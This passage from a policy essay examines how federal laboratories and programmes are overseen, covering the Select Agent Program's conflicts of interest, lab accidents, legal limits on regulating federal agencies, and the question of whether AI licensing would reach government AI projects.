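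The Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page reports that since 2003 there have been no confirmed thefts from registered laboratories, no deaths among their workers and no reported illness among the public from this work. This is a good record, but it covers only the agents and toxins on the program's list at the time, which now number 63. In 2012 a researcher at a Department of Veterans Affairs medical centre in San Francisco died after working with meningitis bacteria, which are not select agents.

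### Two regulators inside two operators

CDC runs its half of the programme through the Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance in Atlanta, part of the agency's Office of Readiness and Response, according to CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance*. APHIS runs the other half through the Division of Agricultural Select Agents and Toxins in Beltsville, Maryland, part of its Emergency and Regulatory Compliance Services, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Leadership* page.

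CDC and APHIS also own registered laboratories, so the head of each agency is responsible for both the inspectors and the scientists whose work those inspectors might have to stop. Many of the experts GAO consulted doubted that the programme could be entirely independent under this arrangement.

The conflict affects only a minority of laboratories. About 30 of the 230 registered in 2024 were federal, and only some of those belonged to CDC or USDA. But a few of the CDC and USDA laboratories do very dangerous work. CDC's Atlanta site, for instance, holds one of the world's two authorised stocks of smallpox virus, though the World Health Organization also sends its own teams to inspect that work.

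Officials from both agencies defended the arrangement to GAO. They said that inspectors who encounter an unfamiliar technique can ask a CDC or APHIS scientist about it, and that the agencies can provide extra money and administrative help. CDC officials added that being in an office for emergency preparedness helps the inspectors respond quickly to accidents. Both agencies had also kept the inspectors and almost all the laboratories in separate divisions, with different managers below the head of the agency. The exception was a group of APHIS laboratories in the same division as the APHIS inspectors, and CDC was responsible for inspecting those.

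The argument about expertise is a good one, because few people outside the field understand this work. But the officials also said they tried to limit how much inspectors relied on the agencies' scientists, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Access to those scientists is the main advantage of the programme's position, but the programme becomes less independent the more it relies on them.

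CDC also decides who runs its half of the programme. Grant reported in *CDC Reassigns Lab Regulation Chief* that the agency replaced the director, Robbin Weyant, in November 2015, after accidents in its own laboratories and a critical internal review. CDC did not explain the decision. It may well have wanted a stricter regulator, but it could use the same power to remove a director for being too strict.

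Some of the programme's leaders have come from laboratories it regulates. Shelley Jorgensen, the current director of CDC's division, was previously the responsible official at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Samuel Edwin, a previous director, held the same post at the institute from 2008 to 2016, according to CDC's *Director, Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance*. Both had spent years making a large military laboratory follow the rules, which is useful experience for a regulator. The institute had its work stopped while Edwin ran the division, which is some evidence against the usual worry that such regulators will go easy on their former employer.

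### Attempts to separate the inspectors from the laboratories

The agencies have made several changes, mostly after outsiders complained. In 2003, CDC moved its inspectors into its preparedness office, which had no registered laboratories, after criticism from GAO and the inspector general of CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). Until APHIS reorganised in 2013, its inspectors reported to a director whose division included laboratories that they inspected.

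The agencies also agreed to inspect each other. In 2012 they signed a memorandum under which APHIS would provide the lead inspector at every CDC laboratory. An amendment in March 2015 had CDC lead the inspections of all USDA laboratories.

APHIS broke the new rule within months. In May 2015 it led an inspection of a laboratory run by its own scientists and those of the Agricultural Research Service, another part of USDA. It also led inspections of an Agricultural Research Service laboratory in November and an APHIS laboratory in December. APHIS officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment. Nothing suggests that these inspections were lenient, but the programme had no procedure for checking that the right agency was in charge.

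In December 2017 the agencies adopted a joint procedure to prevent this. According to GAO, they now check who will lead an inspection before they schedule it and again before it takes place. But the procedure also reduced the number of laboratories covered by the special rule.

| Owner of the laboratory | Lead agency from 2012 | From March 2015 | From December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | APHIS | APHIS | APHIS |
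| APHIS | Depends on the agent | CDC | CDC |
| Other parts of USDA | Depends on the agent | CDC | Depends on the agent |
| Other parts of HHS | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent |

APHIS can therefore lead inspections of Agricultural Research Service laboratories again, although both agencies are part of USDA. CDC can likewise lead inspections at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), although both are part of HHS. CDC officials saw no conflict in inspecting HHS laboratories outside CDC. That is reasonable in terms of daily management, since CDC doesn't run NIH, but both agencies answer to the same secretary.

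Having a lead inspector from another agency also helps less if the rest of the team works for the agency under inspection. CDC inspectors still take part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they know more about human diseases. In 2017 APHIS had only 11 inspector positions, compared with CDC's 51, and some APHIS inspectors said they depended on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge. An APHIS inspector leading an inspection of a CDC laboratory could therefore need a CDC employee to explain the laboratory's problems.

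### What the 2017 audit found

GAO used its five elements of oversight to examine the programme between July 2016 and October 2017. The auditors read the programme's rules, inspection data and enforcement records, and interviewed its inspectors and managers as well as representatives of 18 registered laboratories. They also held a two-day meeting with 18 experts, whom the National Academy of Sciences helped choose. For comparison, they visited Britain and Canada and interviewed officials from four other European countries.

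The laboratories were not a representative sample, and two of the experts worked for the British and Canadian regulators that GAO presented as alternatives. But GAO's conclusion about independence hardly depends on opinion, because the agencies' organisation charts show the inspectors and the laboratories under the same agency heads.

The audit found shortcomings in all five elements. Its findings on inspections may matter more for safety than those on independence. Because Congress created the programme to stop terrorists from obtaining pathogens, inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and comparing them with inventories. Some laboratories complained that inspectors checked whether a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. Experts pointed out that a thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more, leaving the count unchanged. Nobody had reported a theft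 since 2003, and the recent serious incidents had all been safety failures.

APHIS officials replied that Congress had told them to concentrate on security. They added that an inspector can easily see whether a door has a lock but not whether scientists carry out a procedure safely every day. They were right that daily practice is hard to inspect, and a fully independent inspector would have the same problem.

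The programme was also unusually secretive for a regulator. It did not tell the public where the registered laboratories were, which agents they held or what rules they had broken. Some secrecy makes sense when the agents could be used as weapons, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether federal laboratories get special treatment.

HHS and USDA agreed with all 11 recommendations, and GAO has since closed them as implemented. In 2018, APHIS put in writing that its chief inspector reports directly to the head of the agency. An external review of the programme's independence, finished in March 2019, made eight more recommendations, and the programme had acted on some of them by September 2020. The programme planned to have an independent board regularly assess the risks of its structure, and it began to schedule inspections according to each laboratory's size, agents and past violations.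 These steps make the conflict of interest easier to manage, but both offices remain inside agencies that own laboratories.

### Live anthrax from CDC and the Army

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them, then sent the material to CDC laboratories with less protection before confirming that the treatment had worked. About a week later, staff noticed bacteria growing on a test plate. Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live anthrax, but nobody fell ill.

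APHIS inspected the laboratories after the accident and found anthrax in unlocked refrigerators, expired disinfectant, and some employees who had waited days for a medical examination. Inspectors from another agency can evidently be frank, at least after an accident that has made the news. But APHIS was already supposed to lead inspections at CDC before the accident, and these had not prevented it. CDC's own management then closed the laboratory and temporarily stopped transfers of material from all its high-containment laboratories.

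A month later, according to GAO, NIH found forgotten smallpox vials, several decades old, in a storeroom the Food and Drug Administration used on NIH's grounds. Registration could not have helped, because inspectors can only check agents that a laboratory knows it has.

The Army was responsible for the largest of these failures. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been mistakenly shipping live anthrax for 12 years. Nearly 200 laboratories around the world had received it, many of them expecting harmless samples for research or for testing equipment. Dugway had used radiation to kill the bacteria, but neither the treatment nor the tests for surviving bacteria were reliable. According to GAO, the shipments caused no infections.

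Outside inspection failed here, as did the Army's own safety checks. CDC had no organisational tie to Dugway and no use for its anthrax samples, but it missed the problem for more than a decade. Some of the experts at the 2017 meeting thought the programme had paid too little attention to whether laboratories' procedures worked. The programme replied that laboratories are responsible for proving this themselves. Since January 2017 its rules have at least required laboratories to validate their methods of killing select agents.

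In August 2016 GAO reported on how often laboratories had failed to fully inactivate dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program had counted 10 cases between 2003 and 2015, but GAO found 11 more. GAO also found that the programme had referred various laboratories to the HHS inspector general over such cases, but had not referred HHS laboratories for two incidents in 2014.

Those two incidents are the best evidence that the programme's position affected its decisions, because the laboratories it spared belonged to the same department as CDC. But the programme had no clear criteria for referrals and was inconsistent in other cases too, which could also explain those decisions. CDC and the inspector general agreed on criteria in June 2017, and that September the programme finished written guidance that matches possible penalties to the severity of a violation.

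### The halt at Fort Detrick

In July 2019, the CDC ordered the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick to stop working with select agents and suspended its registration. The institute studies diseases such as Ebola and plague to protect soldiers from them.

In May 2018, a flood wrecked the steam plant that sterilised the institute's waste water, so the institute switched to treating the water with chemicals. In June 2019, CDC inspectors found that the new system had mechanical problems and that staff did not consistently follow containment procedures. The Army said that nobody had fallen ill and that nothing dangerous had escaped.

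The institute resumed some work in November 2019 and returned to full operation at the end of March 2020. A civilian agency had stopped research at an important military laboratory for four months and restricted it for another four. No outside agency can stop or restrict work at a DOE weapons plant over nuclear safety. At Los Alamos, the safety board found serious departures from DOE's rules in 2013, but the decision to stop work belonged to the laboratory and DOE.

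CDC had two advantages that DOE's own regulators lack. It did not need the institute's research to meet its targets, and the suspension took effect without a court case or a fine. CDC also acted before anyone had been hurt, when the power to stop work is most useful.

However, the halt meant the institute was still not fully open when COVID-19 reached the United States and the country needed laboratories that could handle dangerous viruses. CDC could not have foreseen the pandemic, but people who worry about regulators interrupting defence work can point to this example. Other laboratories could take over some of the institute's research, whereas no other plant could have replaced Los Alamos's pit production.

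CDC initially declined to explain the suspension in detail, citing national security. The public learned that the laboratory had closed but had little official information to judge whether the closure was justified.

### Which penalties reach a federal laboratory?

Suspension is the programme's strongest practical tool against a federal laboratory. In principle, HHS and USDA could also fine the laboratory, because the 2002 law lets them fine any "person" who breaks the rules, and that term includes federal bodies. In 2017 the maximum fine was $500,000 per violation for a laboratory and $250,000 for an individual.

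GAO reported that the HHS inspector general has decided not to fine federal laboratories. A fine would only move money from one part of the government to another, and disputing it would add costs. The inspector general also considers fines less effective than corrective action plans. USDA would consider a fine if it seemed more likely to change a laboratory's behaviour, but as of October 2017 neither department had fined a federal laboratory.

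The inspector general's view is sensible as far as money is concerned. But federal laboratories, unlike private ones, usually face no penalty between a corrective plan and a shutdown. A regulator may hesitate to suspend important research over a moderate violation, and the laboratory's managers probably know this. Criminal penalties, which include up to five years in prison, are of little use because most violations are not crimes.

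The Federal Select Agent Program has rarely used its stronger powers against laboratories of any kind in recent years. It reports that in 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It had two laboratories on corrective action plans and referred one to APHIS's investigators, but none to the HHS inspector general.

### Great Britain's separate regulator

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive inspects the government's high-containment laboratories. It is a government agency that protects workers and the public, and it owns none of the laboratories it regulates. Its chief executive answers to the Department for Work and Pensions, and British officials told GAO that the agency controls its own budget and staffing.

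Britain's Health and Safety Executive began regulating pathogen laboratories after a smallpox outbreak in 1978, which probably began in a laboratory at the University of Birmingham, but laboratories that worked with animal diseases stayed under the agriculture ministry and later its successor, the environment department. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby. The environment department licensed and inspected the site, and was also a major customer of the government-funded institute there.

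The government moved inspections to the Health and Safety Executive in 2008 and licensing in 2015. Officials and laboratories told GAO that this had strengthened oversight and given laboratories one regulator instead of several. These are the views of the people involved and do not measure safety. The leak could also have happened under another regulator.

Britain also has an answer to the American argument that inspectors need to work near scientists. The Health and Safety Executive employs specialists in biological safety and consults outside committees on scientific questions. It regulates work with all hazardous pathogens, while a separate office handles security for those that terrorists might want. The Executive publishes its enforcement actions but withholds sensitive details. In July 2017 it had 434 high-containment laboratories on its register.

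Moving the inspectors to a separate agency, the Health and Safety Executive, removed the conflict of interest but did not give them all the powers they have over private laboratories. The Executive cannot fine or prosecute other Crown bodies, which include government departments, so it has to use other enforcement measures against them.

A country can also fix the problem on a smaller scale. Switzerland's regulator once had a laboratory in its own hierarchy, and the government permanently transferred inspection of that laboratory to another jurisdiction. Canada has kept an arrangement more like the American one, with the regulator and some laboratories under the same health minister.

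### What the 2026 research policy changes

A new federal policy adds a review of some experiments at government laboratories but does not change who inspects the laboratories. The policy is dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026), and the White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. Research that might produce such a result can go ahead only after a special review.

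The policy explicitly covers scientists at federal laboratories, including those run by contractors. A scientist who proposes such research must assess the risks with a committee of at least five experts at the institution, none of whom may have a conflict of interest. A single government-wide body then reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation to the agency that would fund it.

The review body is an improvement on leaving the decision entirely to the laboratory and its parent agency. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a report on its recommendations every year. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work needs no review.

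The policy calls the review body "independent third-party", but the funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and the funding agency makes the final decision. When a federal laboratory proposes its own research, that agency may also own the laboratory. The review is therefore advisory, like the safety board's oversight, although it takes place before the work starts. An agency can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if the research is critical to national security.

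The main penalty, a loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years, also fits universities better than government laboratories. For a federal laboratory, it would require the laboratory's own department to stop funding part of the department's programme, which seems unlikely except after a scandal.

The agencies were supposed to create the review body within 90 days, a deadline in October 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned date for carrying out the policy. An earlier suspension of this research remains in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

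The Select Agent Program's regulations are unchanged, so a federal laboratory with a listed pathogen must still register with CDC or APHIS, even if the new body has approved the experiment. Purely computational research is exempt from the new ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A federal laboratory could therefore use an AI model to design a more dangerous virus without asking the review body, and would have to seek approval only when it planned to make the virus.

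## Why is it hard for one part of government to license or punish another?

The CDC could halt work at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, but as of October 2017 neither of the departments that run the Select Agent Program had ever fined a federal laboratory. Federal agencies are often hard to regulate. States need permission from Congress to regulate federal sites, and federal regulators answer to the same President as the agencies they regulate. Secrecy can also keep a regulator from knowing enough about a project to judge it, or from knowing it exists.

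### Immunity from state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since 1819 the courts have inferred from this that a state may not control the federal government's own work. In 1920, for example, they ruled that Maryland could not make a post office driver pass a state test before driving a mail truck.

Kentucky ran into this rule in the 1970s. It required a state permit for every source of air pollution and asked several federal sites to apply, including Army bases, two Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) power plants and the Atomic Energy Commission's uranium enrichment plant at Paducah. The sites supplied or offered the data Kentucky wanted but refused to apply for permits, so the state sued.

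In 1970 Congress told federal agencies to comply with state "requirements" on air pollution, because they had done little when merely asked to cooperate. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of the federal sites, holding that these requirements included emission limits and timetables but not permits. A plant without a permit may not operate even if it meets every limit, so a permit rule would let a state official close a federal installation. The justices would accept that only if Congress had made its intention "clear and unambiguous".

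Congress can meet that test by writing a clearer law, and it did so later in 1976. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal hazardous-waste law, requires federal sites to obey state and federal waste rules, "including any requirement for permits".

DOE still thought its weapons plants were exempt from the waste law, which does not apply to activities under the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws are inconsistent. DOE argued that they were inconsistent as a whole. The waste law gave states a role in permits, but the Atomic Energy Act gave them no part in licensing federal plants; it left standards to the states and EPA, but the Act let DOE set its own; and it required inspectors to have access, but the Act restricted access to nuclear secrets.

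The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the rest of the executive branch, rejected this argument. Its February 1984 opinion, *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*, concluded that the weapons plants generally needed waste permits. Two months later a federal court reached a similar result in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel*, the case about the Y-12 plant in Tennessee that later helped the FBI get into Rocky Flats. A private environmental group had brought the case under the waste law, which lets citizens sue.

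The Office of Legal Counsel left some exceptions. DOE need not follow a particular waste rule if following it would disclose restricted nuclear data, prevent work that the Atomic Energy Act authorises, or conflict with operational needs unique to making nuclear material or components. A state may not close a weapons plant by refusing it a permit under such a rule. The President can also exempt a site when this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". Under the 1970 air pollution law, such an exemption lasted at most a year unless the President renewed it, and the President had to report each one to Congress with the reasons.

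### Fines for past violations

A permit is weaker if an agency can break its terms and pay nothing. Ohio sought $250,000 in fines from DOE for past pollution at its Fernald uranium plant, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not waived the government's immunity from such fines. States could ask a court to order DOE to comply, and to fine it if it disobeyed, but they could not fine it for past violations.

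Congress reversed most of that ruling within six months with the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*. The act waives the federal government's immunity under the waste laws for orders, permit fees and fines, "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive". It lets states with approved programmes inspect federal sites. EPA must take administrative action against a federal agency in the same way as against anyone else, although that agency can confer with EPA's head before an order becomes final.

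When President George H. W. Bush signed the act, he said that agencies would pay fines from their own budgets, so that the fines would keep their "coercive effect" (Bush 1992, *Statement on Signing Legislation Waiving Federal Immunity*). If the money came from the government's general fund for legal judgments instead, an agency that broke the law would lose nothing. Paying from agency budgets partly answers the health department's inspector general's objection that a fine only moves money around the government, because the official who runs the offending programme has less to spend, even though the taxpayer is no better off.

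The act also has gaps:

- Agencies are exempt from criminal penalties, though their employees are not.
- DOE is immune from fines for storing mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, for longer than the law allows, as long as it follows a treatment plan that the state or EPA has approved and ordered it to carry out.
- The waiver covers only waste. The 1992 ruling still protects federal agencies from fines for past violations of the Clean Water Act, and appeals courts disagree about whether states can punish them under the Clean Air Act.

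A waiver also doesn't allow a state to treat the federal government worse than everyone else. In 2018 Washington State made it easier for sick workers at Hanford to claim compensation, by presuming that their work had caused certain illnesses. The law applied only to people who worked for the federal government there, mostly through its contractors. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in *United States v. Washington* (2022), because Congress had let states apply their compensation laws to federal sites but had not clearly allowed them to single those sites out. Hanford's unusual hazards gave the state a good reason for a special rule, but a state that wants to regulate a hazard found only at federal sites has to write a general law or get Congress to permit a special one.

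### New Mexico's penalties

New Mexico used these powers after the drum from Los Alamos burst at WIPP in 2014. That December it proposed penalties of about $54 million against DOE and its contractors for violating the two sites' hazardous-waste permits. Roughly two-thirds of the total was for Los Alamos, where workers had packed the drum.

DOE settled with New Mexico in January 2016 for about $74 million. Instead of paying fines, it agreed to fund projects in the state, including repairs to the roads that waste trucks use, better water systems at Los Alamos and an emergency centre near WIPP. The state got more than it had first demanded, without a trial. But DOE needed some of those roads itself, so the settlement punished it less than a fine of the same size would have.

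A state can penalise a nuclear weapons laboratory when Congress has clearly allowed it, as this case shows, but the permission is narrow. The waste law excludes the main kinds of nuclear material, so New Mexico could regulate the chemicals in the drum but not the plutonium. The state has no say over the safety basis of the plant where workers handle plutonium, although an accident there could do much more damage. Its control over waste does give it some influence over everything else, because a laboratory that cannot ship its waste will eventually run out of room. New Mexico has that kind of influence through the WIPP permit, which it has moved to revoke.

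### Why federal agencies seldom sue each other

Federal regulators do not face the problem of state immunity. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC fine any "person" who breaks its rules, and defines "person" to include most government agencies. But it is hard to force an agency to pay if it refuses.

In 1986, radioactive material spilled from a barrel at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a fine of $102,500 because the base had not properly reported the spill. In 1988, the Air Force objected that one part of the executive branch could not fine another until the President had resolved their disagreement, and that no court could hear a lawsuit between them.

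In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989), William Barr, later Attorney General, agreed with about half of this. He wrote that the President must have the chance to review a dispute between agencies but does not have to use it, so the NRC could impose the fine unless the President stepped in.

Collecting the fine was harder, because federal courts may decide only real disputes between opposing parties, and the Office of Legal Counsel considers two executive agencies to be, in effect, the same party. Courts have heard some apparent exceptions. In 1949, for example, the Supreme Court allowed *United States v. Interstate Commerce Commission* because the government's real opponents were railways that it accused of overcharging. A fine on the Air Force involved no such private party.

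The law leaves collection of NRC fines to the Attorney General, who may reduce or drop them. In 1980 the NRC asked Congress for the power to collect fines itself, and Congress refused. If an agency contests an NRC fine, the Attorney General or the President will therefore decide the dispute, and both may care about the agency's mission as well as its safety.

Agencies sometimes give in. The Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Defense Department, ran the research reactor at the military medical institute in Maryland under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It dropped its constitutional objection in June 1989, the same month as Barr's opinion. That August, the NRC's *Order Imposing a Civil Monetary Penalty* (1989) fined it $2,500. The fine was partly meant to ensure that employees could raise safety concerns without fear of reprisal, since a former employee had complained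 of being punished for doing so. The sum was trivial, but the order put the violations on the public record.

EPA has similar powers over federal agencies. When the Defense Department disputed them, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997) concluded that the Clean Air Act clearly allowed EPA to fine other agencies. It also found this constitutional because the President could still review the dispute. In 2000 the Office reached the same conclusion about fines for leaking underground tanks. In 1994, however, it had refused to let the housing department enforce the Fair Housing Act against other agencies, because Congress had not expressly authorized this. A new regulator would probably fail the same test if its law mentioned only "persons" or "developers" without defining them to include federal agencies.

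These opinions bind the executive branch in practice, but they are not court rulings, and the Justice Department has an interest in keeping control of such disputes. One appeals court took a different view and heard a case between EPA and the TVA, a federal power company with its own lawyers, over pollution from coal plants. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court whether two agencies under the President could litigate against each other, and in 2004 the justices declined to take the case.

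### The President's control of regulators

Congress tried to make the NRC partly independent of the President. Its five commissioners serve fixed terms, and by law the President may remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". That protection mattered especially for federal facilities, because a commissioner could rule against the President's own departments without being fired for it.

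This protection has largely disappeared since 2025. On 18 February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their significant regulations to the White House for review. The order also barred executive branch employees from advancing an official interpretation of the law that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's. If the Justice Department decided that a DOE project needed no licence, the NRC's lawyers could hardly argue that it did.

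On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the former NRC chairman who later questioned DOE's rewritten safety orders. Hanson's term was due to run until 2029, according to Morgan Lewis' *Leadership at the NRC* (2025), and the White House told him by email. He said the President had acted "without cause, contrary to existing law" (ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Commissioner Hanson terminated by President Trump*, 2025). No President had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency began in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025) described the dismissal as part of Trump's effort to gain more control over independent regulators. There is no sign that it was related to a government facility, but the remaining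 commissioners could see that their terms no longer protected them.

Hanson's dismissal would have been hard to defend under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress limit the President's power to dismiss members of such commissions. Trump had also dismissed Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement because of the 1935 decision, and the government appealed. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled for the President by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

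The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, so the President must be able to remove anyone who uses it. The dissenters answered that the Constitution says nothing specific about removal and that Congress had relied on independent commissions for more than a century. The majority's view has some merit where two agencies disagree, because voters can hold a President responsible for choosing between safety and defence but cannot vote out a commissioner. Its drawback is that the President then decides whether the President's own departments are safe enough.

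The ruling formally covers only the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) calls the legal footing of similar protections at other agencies "precarious". The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) goes further and includes the NRC among the agencies whose members the President can now remove at will. That is probably right, because the justices counted issuing binding regulations and deciding cases as executive power, and the NRC does both. The same day, they made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which the NRC does not share.

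Congress still has other ways to limit a President's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a large majority that includes members from both parties, before a commission can act. Such rules would make it harder for a President to push through a weak licence. But they would do little to help a regulator act against the President's wishes, and could hinder it, as a quorum rule has hindered the safety board.

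### Secrecy

An inspector needs a security clearance to see classified work, and a "need to know", meaning that the inspector's duties require that particular information. The executive branch decides both. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the President's authority over clearances to the Constitution and said courts should be reluctant to interfere unless Congress has provided otherwise.

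Getting security clearances for inspectors is a manageable problem. The NRC clears its own staff for nuclear secrets, and the safety board's inspectors have clearances too. The need-to-know rule causes more trouble, because the agency under inspection is often the first to judge what an inspector needs to know. NNSA's refusals to the safety board in 2026, including its claims of privilege, were mostly about relevance and internal deliberations, not clearances.

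Some programmes are so secret that a regulator may not know they exist. The Defense Department's special access programmes restrict information to a list of approved people, and the Secretary of Defense may inform only the leaders of the relevant congressional committees about the most sensitive ones. Their budgets are classified, as are those of most intelligence programmes. Regulators can find ordinary government projects through budget requests and contracts, but a classified budget hides those records.

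EPA inspected a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, popularly known as Area 51, after former workers sued in 1994. They believed that burning waste in open pits had made them ill. The waste law required EPA to inspect federal sites, and its inspectors went in over the months after the workers sued. But in 1995 President Clinton exempted the site from any waste rule that would reveal classified information about it, and the workers never saw the inspection results. In 1998 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case against the Air Force because trying it would have exposed state secrets.

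The inspection shows that a federal regulator with cleared staff can get access to secret projects. But secrecy did keep out the public, the press and the courts, which normally notice when a regulator is too lenient. A regulator's independence therefore matters more when the projects it oversees are secret, and the Slaughter ruling has weakened that independence.

### A federal reactor with an NRC licence

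Despite these obstacles, the NRC regulates a large government-owned research reactor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, runs it at Gaithersburg, Maryland, to produce neutrons for studying materials. The exemptions for DOE and the military don't cover the Department of Commerce, so NIST needs a licence, as a university would.

On 3 February 2021 the reactor was starting up after refuelling when a fuel element overheated and partly melted. Workers had not latched it firmly in place, so it had shifted and lost much of its cooling water. Radiation monitors triggered an automatic shutdown. Some workers were contaminated, but the doses to them and to the public stayed below the legal limits.

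The fuel had become hotter than the safety limit in the licence. Under NRC rules, a reactor that exceeds such a limit must shut down and may not restart until the NRC allows it. The NRC sent a special inspection team within days. In March 2022 it reported seven apparent violations and found weaknesses in NIST's training, procedures and safety culture. NIST had asked in October 2021 for permission to restart, but the NRC did not give it until March 2023.

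The NRC and NIST settled the violations through mediation. An August 2022 order required NIST to make many improvements, including an outside assessment of its safety culture, but imposed no fine. The NRC did not need a fine, because losing the reactor for two years hurt NIST and the scientists who use it far more than any likely penalty would have. The rule against restarting also applied without a lawsuit or the Attorney General's help. If NIST had defied the rule, the NRC would have had the same difficulty in court as it had with the Air Force, but an agency that openly runs a reactor without permission is in a much weaker position than one that disputes a fine.

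The NRC also deserves some of the blame. Its inspector general concluded in 2023 that the agency had failed to spot problems with how NIST moved fuel before the accident. Outside licensing didn't prevent the accident, but it meant that an agency that didn't depend on the reactor for research decided when it was fit to run.

NIST was in some ways an easy case. Its work is open, no weapon depends on it, and its scientists could use other neutron sources for some of their experiments. The President had no obvious reason to intervene. The regulator would face much more pressure over a plutonium plant or a secret programme with a deadline. The case therefore shows that licensing a federal facility is legally workable, but not that the licence would hold up if it seriously conflicted with defence needs.

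### What Congress could change

The Constitution makes the federal government immune from state law, but Congress can waive that immunity and let states require permits and impose fines. It has done so for hazardous waste at weapons plants, without obvious harm to national security. It could do the same for other hazards, as long as the statute states the waiver clearly.

The President's control over federal agencies is the one obstacle Congress cannot remove. If the Justice Department's reading is correct, no statute can let one federal agency sue another over a purely internal dispute. After the Slaughter ruling, Congress probably cannot protect the head of a licensing agency from dismissal either. But it can make interference more visible, as the waste and air laws already do. Under those laws, only the President can grant exemptions, which are temporary and must be reported to Congress,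 so a President who wants an unsafe plant to stay open must take responsibility for that decision.

Secrecy is an obstacle that Congress can only partly remove. The President has a constitutional role in deciding who sees classified information, but Congress wrote much of the law on nuclear secrets and special access programmes. It can create inspectors with security clearances, define what they need to know and require reports to its own committees. However, it cannot publish the inspectors' full findings without revealing the secrets.

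The rules that keep the NRC from regulating the weapons complex are ordinary laws that Congress could repeal, not constitutional limits. They are the contractor exemption, the military exemption and the ban on spending money to license defence facilities.

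## Would AI licensing cover government and national-security AI projects?

AI licensing probably wouldn't cover government and national-security projects, judging by the laws and bills written so far. None of the main American or European ones requires an AI developer to get a regulator's permission before operating. Most make developers publish safety plans, report incidents or hire auditors, and even these weaker duties mostly don't cover what a government does with its own AI. Meanwhile, the US government is preparing to train large AI systems and already runs commercial ones on classified networks.

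### What the government builds and buys

In November 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to build an AI platform for science and national security, under the name Genesis Mission. The platform is meant to connect supercomputers at the national laboratories with federal research data and train "scientific foundation models", large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. A month later DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations, including the leading AI developers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

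DOE already has the machines to train a very powerful model, one that would reach the threshold in most of the American bills, 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons for NNSA on about 44,000 processors. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision used to train AI. If the machine ran at a third of its theoretical speed, it would do about 1.5 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ (1.5 × 10^19) ≈ 6.7 million seconds, or about 11 weeks. It would have to stop its weapons work for that time, and there is no public sign that NNSA plans this. But a law with that threshold could apply to a government laboratory in practice.

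The armed forces mostly buy their AI. The Defense Department opened a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff commercial chatbots, starting with Google's. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which helps analysts and commanders identify targets. In 2026 the department announced an agreement with seven AI companies to use their systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

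Some models are available only to government users. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers working in classified settings. The same year, OpenAI put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists at the weapons laboratories. Independent researchers find many of the faults in public models, but they can't test a version that exists only on a classified network.

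### Who reviews these systems now

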